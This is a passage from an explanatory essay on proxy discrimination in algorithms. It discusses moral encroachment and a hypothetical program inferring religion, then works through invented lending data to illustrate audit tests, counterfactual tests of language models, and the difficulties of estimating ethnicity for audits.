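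Critics reply that this confuses evidence with ethics. A loss of 20 points is a reason not to act on the statistic, but it doesn't make the woman less likely to be observant. Georgi Gardiner explains the Cosmos Club case without appealing to morality, by arguing that the woman at the club overlooked the relevant possibility that Franklin was a member. Basu answers that the woman should have considered this possibility even if Franklin had been on the staff, because it would have been racist not to.

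For software, much of this dispute makes no practical difference. A program can store a probability of 90% and compare it with a threshold, and its designers have to set that threshold by the harm that errors would do, whether or not that harm also affects justification. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's version suits software better than most because it concerns accepting a claim, meaning treating it as settled, rather than merely thinking it likely. She also points out that members of a stereotyped group bear a disproportionate share of the risk of such mistakes; a Black club member, for example, may face the same mistake every week.

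Basu also claims that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, which thresholds can't capture. She argues for this in *The wrongs of racist beliefs* (2018) by discussing the "supposedly rational racist", whose beliefs fit the evidence that an unjust world provides. It is unclear how this would apply to a program, which may not have beliefs. If it has none, only the people who build or use it could wrong the woman in this way.

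### Where the positions part

Small changes to the example show how the four positions differ. The table shows whether someone who holds each position would object if the program gave the woman religious advice without asking.

| Situation | All available information | Autonomy | Harm | Moral encroachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has written that she left the religion | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the advice hurts her | Yes |
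| She has written nothing, and the program could ask | Yes, if her answer counts as available | Yes, if her answer counts as available | Yes, if errors cost more than asking | Yes, if an error would be serious |
| The program can't ask, and little is at stake | No | No | No | No |
| She is observant and glad of the advice, but the program didn't ask | Yes, if her answer counts as available | Yes, if her answer counts as available | No, unless it adds to stigma | Yes, if an error would have been serious |

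None of the four accounts rules out using the 90% figure entirely, and under all of them the program has a reason to ask when a mistake would be serious and asking takes little effort. They differ most on lucky guesses. If the program happens to be right, there is little to object to under the harm account, but under the others how it reached its conclusion can still be criticised.

### A machine more accurate than any person

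Suppose the program improves from misjudging 100 users in 1,000 to misjudging only 10, fewer than any human adviser would. People could no longer complain that a human would have understood them better, and errors would do less harm. But the woman would still be a better source on her own faith than the program. As long as the program could ask users instead of guessing, the 10 it misjudged would have the same complaint as the original 100.

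Suppose the program is never wrong. All objections about error and missing information then disappear. Groups could still get different results, as they do with Thomsen's perfect cancer test, but Thomsen does not consider this an objection in itself.

Correct predictions can still do harm. In another of Thomsen's examples, a prison system refuses parole to people who a program predicts will reoffend. The refusal is bad for the prisoner whether the prediction is right or wrong, though protecting future victims may justify it. Predictions can also stigmatize people even when they are correct. And if a program correctly predicts which advice the woman would choose and hides the rest, it still takes the choice away from her.

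Other objections concern what institutions owe to everyone they judge. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether American courts could justly use software that predicts reoffending even if it showed no racial disparity. Detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents, and defendants may be unable to understand or challenge the prediction. Narayanan also thinks having to perform for an automated system demeans job applicants. A perfect program would reduce the need for appeals, but people could still want an explanation or object to the procedure.

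The privacy objection grows stronger as accuracy improves. Basu suggests, with some hesitation, that even a true belief can wrong someone, as when a burglar reads a person's love letters. If the woman has hidden her loss of faith from her family, a program that infers it from her reading habits exposes her secret, which a wrong guess would not have done.

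## How to test a place or culture parameter and what to use instead

A lender or an auditor can test whether an address helps predict repayment and how far it acts as a proxy for ethnicity. *Big Data and Discrimination*, a paper on algorithmic pricing of loans and insurance, recommends testing a pricing rule in a controlled environment before a company uses it. This also makes lenders easier to compare. The first four tests below suit models that score people, and the fifth suits language models.

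Suppose a lender has made trial loans to 10,000 people with clean credit records. It knows each borrower's district and whether they repaid, but nothing else that distinguishes them. An outside auditor has asked the borrowers about their ethnic origin and whether they had steady pay.

| District | Ethnic group | Borrowers | Without steady pay | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | Minority | 1,200 | 600 | 156 (13%) |
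| East | Majority | 800 | 160 | 56 (7%) |
| Elsewhere | Minority | 800 | 320 | 88 (11%) |
| Elsewhere | Majority | 7,200 | 720 | 360 (5%) |

In the East, 10.6% of borrowers defaulted, compared with 5.6% elsewhere. If the lender again earns €100 on each loan repaid and loses €1,000 on each default, it breaks even at a default rate of about 9%, so it plans to refuse everyone in the East.

### Does the district predict default within each ethnic group?

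The auditor needs each borrower's ethnicity and outcome for this test. The default rates of the two areas differ by 5 percentage points overall, but by only 2 points among both minority and majority borrowers. The other 3 points arise because minority borrowers default more often and are concentrated in the East, as the omitted-variable formula predicts. A large drop in the difference when borrowers of the same ethnicity are compared counts against the parameter.

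Yang and Dobbie's *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) gives a similar example with 100 invented defendants. A criminal record raises the predicted chance of missing a court date by 70.7 points if the model leaves out race, and by 54.1 points if it includes race. The 16.6-point difference arises because the record stands in for race when race is left out.

The test can mislead because the remaining 2 points may not be caused by the place. In the invented data, about 3% of borrowers with steady pay default and about 23% of those without it do, whatever their district or ethnicity. The East has more defaults only because fewer of its residents have steady pay. An auditor who hadn't asked about pay would wrongly attribute those 2 points to the district.

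Differences between areas are also harder to measure in small groups. Among the 2,000 minority borrowers, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points either way, so chance alone could have produced a gap of 2 points. The later calculations treat the rates as exact.

### Can someone work out ethnicity from the inputs?

The auditor trains a second model to predict ethnicity from the lender's inputs, using people whose ethnicity is known. Labelling everyone in the East as minority and everyone else as majority is right for 84% of the borrowers, compared with 80% for labelling everybody as majority. If the auditor picks one minority and one majority borrower at random, a prediction based on district gives the minority borrower the higher probability of being minority 75% of the time, counting ties as half. This second measure is more useful because a model can't score well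 on it by ignoring a small group.

A high figure is a warning, but it doesn't show that the lender's model uses the information. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, therefore look for parts of a model that both correlate closely with a protected characteristic and influence the model's output. Such a part can combine several inputs that each reveal little about the characteristic on their own.

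The test also flags inputs that a lender has good reason to use. Among minority borrowers, 46% lack steady pay, compared with 11% of majority borrowers, so pay also carries information about ethnicity. But unlike the district, pay separates good risks from bad ones equally well within both groups. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could cap proxy power. A cap applied without the first test might ban pay along with the district.

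### How much accuracy does the model lose without the district?

The third test needs outcomes but no ethnic data. The auditor fits the model with and without the parameter and compares the predictions for people whose records were not used in the fitting. If removing the parameter reduces accuracy only a little, the lender has little reason to keep it. The table also shows how many people in each group the lender would approve.

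| Model uses | Defaulter scores as riskier than repayer | Profit | Minority approved | Majority approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District | 56% of pairs | €307,200 | 40% | 90% |
| Neither | 50% | €274,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Steady pay | 74% | €549,400 | 54% | 89% |
| Steady pay and district | 74% | €549,400 | 54% | 89% |

The result depends on the model's other inputs. Deleting the district costs the lender €33,200 if nothing replaces it, but nothing if the model includes pay. A company can make almost any input look indispensable by comparing it with a poor alternative.

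Deleting an input may leave the decisions unchanged because other proxies, such as surnames, supply the same information. An unchanged result therefore doesn't show that the input was harmless.

The model that uses pay is more profitable and approves more minority applicants than the one that uses the district, so it is a less discriminatory alternative. Upturn's *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that the law should require companies in fields such as lending to make a reasonable search for such alternatives before they use a model. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* would leave the search to plaintiffs, provided they can get data for testing. Sargeant and Magnusson warn against looking only for a better algorithm, because deciding without an algorithm may be less discriminatory.

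### Do the errors fall more heavily on one group?

If the lender refuses everyone in the East, it turns away 59% of the minority borrowers who would have repaid, but only 10% of the majority borrowers who would have. To calculate these rates, the auditor needs to know borrowers' ethnicity and the outcomes of people the rule would refuse. Most lenders don't have those outcomes, so this one made trial loans.

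However, a gap in error rates doesn't prove that a parameter is a proxy for ethnicity. A rule that refuses people without steady pay would still turn away 40% of the minority borrowers who would have repaid and 9% of the majority ones. Yet people with the same pay status have the same risk and get the same decision, whatever their ethnicity. The error rates differ because a larger share of minority borrowers lack steady pay, which may be a reason to help them.

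Sargeant and Magnusson propose a test called conditional estimation parity, which is closer to British law. It compares the errors in estimated risk among people who are alike in the facts a lender may legitimately consider. In the example, every borrower with steady pay has a true risk of 3%. The district model estimates these borrowers' risk at an average of 8.4% for the minority and 6.0% for the majority, which is too high by 5.4 and 3.0 percentage points. The model that uses pay has no such error for either group.

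The weakness of this test is that nobody observes a person's true risk. An auditor has to estimate it with a better model, and the two sides may disagree about which facts are legitimate.

### Does a language model's answer change when only the cue changes?

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) gives an exact form to experiments that change only a name or a dialect in a request. A system does not discriminate through a proxy $P$ if, for any two values $p$ and $p'$,

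$$\Pr(\hat Y\mid do(P=p))=\Pr(\hat Y\mid do(P=p')).$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the system's output, and $do$ means that the tester sets the proxy's value instead of observing it. According to the paper, this is more manageable than intervening on the protected characteristic itself. A tester can swap one name for another, but it is unclear what it would mean to change a person's ethnicity and nothing else.

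The test requires many repetitions because a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose a model recommends seeing a doctor in 62 of 100 answers to users with one name and 55 of 100 to users with another. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 answers for each name, the same percentages would be strong evidence that the name affects the recommendation.

A changed answer is evidence against using the cue only if the answer should have stayed the same. Moving the user from Leeds to Helsinki should change which rules on carers' leave the model gives, but not whether it mentions care homes. Testing a single cue can also mislead, as Tonneau and colleagues found when names and dialects gave conflicting results. A name may suggest an age or a social class as well as an ethnicity, so the auditor should try many names and several kinds of cue.

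Passing the test doesn't show that the answers are good for everyone, because a model that gives all users the advice that suits the majority would also pass.

Removing the cue doesn't always remove its influence. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) shows that leaving out a proxy is enough if the proxy doesn't affect any of the other inputs. The language someone speaks at home doesn't meet this condition in a chat, because it also affects their spelling and word choice.

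### Measure the cause, or ask

If a parameter fails, the best replacement is usually the fact it stood in for. A flood insurer, for instance, can replace postcodes with the height of each house above the river. Suppose a postcode has 1,000 houses, of which 100 near the water can each expect €3,000 of flood damage a year and the rest almost none. If the insurer prices by postcode, every household pays about €300 a year. Pricing by height shifts the charge to the households at risk, but some of them may no longer be able to afford insurance. Whether their neighbours should help to pay is a political question, which is harder to avoid when the insurer measures each house's risk.

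The lender needs to know whether an applicant has steady pay. Asking about it raises profit by €242,200 compared with refusing applicants from the East, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than about €24 per applicant. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate, but a lender can check their answers against a payslip or an income register such as Finland's.

A chatbot can ask even more easily, and users seldom have a reason to lie to it about the advice they want. It should ask about that preference rather than the user's identity. For example, it can ask "Would you like a religious perspective?" without making anyone declare a religion.

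### Use the person's own record

A person's own record is often better evidence about them than their group is, and recent research supports this for language models. In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B interprets a text better when it is also given the author's earlier writing. They trained the model on eight tasks, four of which involved inferring a reviewer's star rating from the review. The others involved inferring a writer's stance on an issue, sentiment, occupation or age.

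Training with the earlier texts improved the results for all four kinds of review and for age. For business reviews, the score rose from 70.9 to 74.4 out of 100. Results for stance and sentiment didn't improve, but few authors in those two tasks had earlier texts in the data. Results for occupation improved in the main run only when the researchers had first given the model further general training on texts grouped by author, but they improved in two repeat runs without that step.

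Adding the earlier texts to the prompt, without training, helped on three tasks and hurt on three. A person's record can also mislead the model. One reviewer had written mostly harsh reviews, and the model predicted one star for their four-star review praising a Chinese meal.

Soni and colleagues use "ecological fallacy" in their own sense, to mean treating texts by the same author as independent. Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Large Human Language Models*, trace this usage to Robinson, but his paper was about correlations between group averages. The 2026 experiment didn't compare using authors' own texts with using their country or culture, so it supports using personal records but doesn't show how much worse a culture parameter would be.

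Personal records can be proxies too. The model's estimates of the writers' ages correlated at 0.92 with their real ages, so someone's old posts can reveal a protected characteristic more precisely than an address does. Soni and colleagues warn of profiling and manipulation. People who have just arrived in a country or just turned eighteen may have no record at all.

### Keep the district but remove its role as a proxy

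Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep a contentious input such as a zip code without letting it stand in for a forbidden one. The lender first fits a model that includes ethnicity. It then makes its predictions as though every applicant had the average ethnicity of the whole population:

$$\hat y=a+b\,z+g\,\bar e .$$

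In the invented data, the default rate $a$ for majority borrowers outside the East is 5%, living in the East ($z=1$) adds $b=2$ points, and belonging to the minority adds $g=6$ points. The minority's share of all borrowers, $\bar e$, is 0.2. The model therefore gives everyone in the East a risk of 8.2% and everyone else 6.2%. The difference is now 2 points, as it is within each ethnic group, and the lender doesn't need to know a new applicant's ethnicity.

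Pope and Sydnor report that their method can eliminate proxy effects while predicting better than a model that drops the contentious inputs. They illustrated it with data from an American programme that ranks people who receive unemployment insurance. According to Coffey Communications' *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models* (2007), the programme estimates who is likely to use up their benefits and refers them to services that help them find work.

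Yang and Dobbie tested a method of this kind on data about defendants awaiting trial in New York City. They also fitted a model to white defendants only and applied it to everyone. Both methods substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms.

The method removes the proxy effect but leaves the ecological fallacy in the broad sense, as a comparison of the estimated risks shows:

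| Method | East, steady pay | East, no steady pay | Elsewhere, steady pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 3% | 23% | 3% |
| District as it stands | 10.6% | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Pope and Sydnor | 8.2% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Drop the district | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Ask about pay | 3% | 23% | 3% |

It also raises a legal difficulty, because the lender must use ethnicity to build the model. American credit law bars race as a variable in a scoring system, and many lawyers regard any use of race in an algorithm as suspect. Yang and Dobbie reply that these methods uphold equal protection because they don't treat any individual differently based on race. In the example, two applicants from the same district always get the same score. *Race-Aware Algorithms* similarly argues that courts should first ask whether taking account of race amounts to discrimination, since American law allows some race-conscious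 efforts to reduce bias.

British law is more permissive because, as Sargeant and Magnusson point out, it has no general ban on knowing or considering a protected characteristic. Including one in a model may be lawful if it improves accuracy and does not lead to less favourable treatment, but they found no official guidance on the question.

### Cap the group's weight, or drop the parameter

Partial pooling gives a person's own record more weight as it grows, and a lender can also cap the weight of the group. Someone with no record then gets an estimate that mixes the district's default rate with the rate for all borrowers. With a cap of 40%, the estimate for a resident of the East is 0.4 × 10.6 + 0.6 × 6.6 = 8.2%, and for anyone else it is 6.2%. Pope and Sydnor's method gives the same figures. The capped formula doesn't use ethnicity, but the lender would need ethnic data to find out that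 the cap must be 40% to remove the proxy effect.

Dropping the parameter is the simplest alternative, but its effect is the hardest to predict. It worked in the invented example because the district was the only input. In a simulation based on real mortgage data, *Big Data and Discrimination* found that restricting a model's inputs can have little effect on disparities and can even widen price gaps. Dropping every input that correlates with race is seldom practical because, as Yang and Dobbie argue, almost all of them do.

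Deleting a proxy can also backfire if a person makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) models a decision-maker who has mistaken beliefs about a group. If a loan officer thinks minority applicants default far more often than they actually do, a score that reflects the true difference can correct that belief. Removing the proxies makes the score less informative about the difference, so the mistaken belief can influence the decision more.

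### The conflict between testing for ethnicity and not collecting it

Three of the four tests on the lending data need data on ethnicity, and so does Pope and Sydnor's method. Prince and Schwarcz therefore propose, among other measures against proxy discrimination, making it mandatory to collect and disclose such data. But American law generally bars lenders from collecting it for loans other than mortgages, and European data protection law restricts it.

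Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* gives good reasons for caution about collecting demographic data: the loss of privacy, uses people didn't agree to, and categories that misdescribe them. It also describes the risks of not having the data, above all that discrimination stays hidden. Companies have a less respectable reason to avoid collecting it, since they may then discover discrimination and become liable if they don't correct it. Asking customers for the data doesn't fully solve the problem, because many don't answer and those who do may be unrepresentative.

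Auditors often estimate ethnicity instead, for example with BISG, which combines surnames and addresses. This is especially awkward for testing a place parameter, because the estimate itself depends partly on place. Suppose the auditor of the invented lender labels everyone in the East as minority and everyone else as majority. The lender then appears to refuse 100% of the minority and none of the majority, when the true figures are 60% and 10%. The first test also becomes impossible, because no labelled group has members in both areas.

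Keeping the probabilities is better. If the auditor counts each resident of the East as 60% minority and everyone else as 10%, the estimated refusal rates are exactly right. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are right on average among people with the same outcome. That holds for refusals here, because the lender refuses everyone in the East and 60% of them belong to the minority.

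The condition fails for defaults because, within each district, the people who default are more likely to belong to the minority than their neighbours are. The same probabilities therefore give estimated default rates of 8.6% for the minority and 6.1% for the majority, when the true rates are 12.2% and 5.2%. Estimates of error rates are also wrong. The rule approves 36% of the minority borrowers who go on to default, but the estimate is 26%. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) shows that more data of the same kind won't correct such errors in tests of error rates. The auditor has to estimate ethnicity from the inputs and the outcome together.

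Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the effect with 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their race. They gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. Then they compared premiums by stated race and by race estimated from names and addresses.

Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when using stated race, and $3.42 higher when using estimated race. For Hispanic voters, using estimated race understated the gap, giving $3.32 instead of $3.55.

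Mislabelling people mixes the groups, which alone would have reduced the gap for Black voters to $1.71. But the method also tends to give people the race of most of their neighbours, which widens the estimated gap because it then partly measures the difference between areas. The error remained after controlling for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, with a gap of $1.74 by stated race and $2.27 by estimated race.

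An outside body can reduce the conflict by holding the ethnic data, as the Dutch statistics office did in the audit of student grants. A lender could submit its scores and outcomes to such an office and get back the test results without learning any customer's origin. The tests would need origin data only for a sample like the 10,000 trial borrowers, so no one would have to ask later applicants about their origin.
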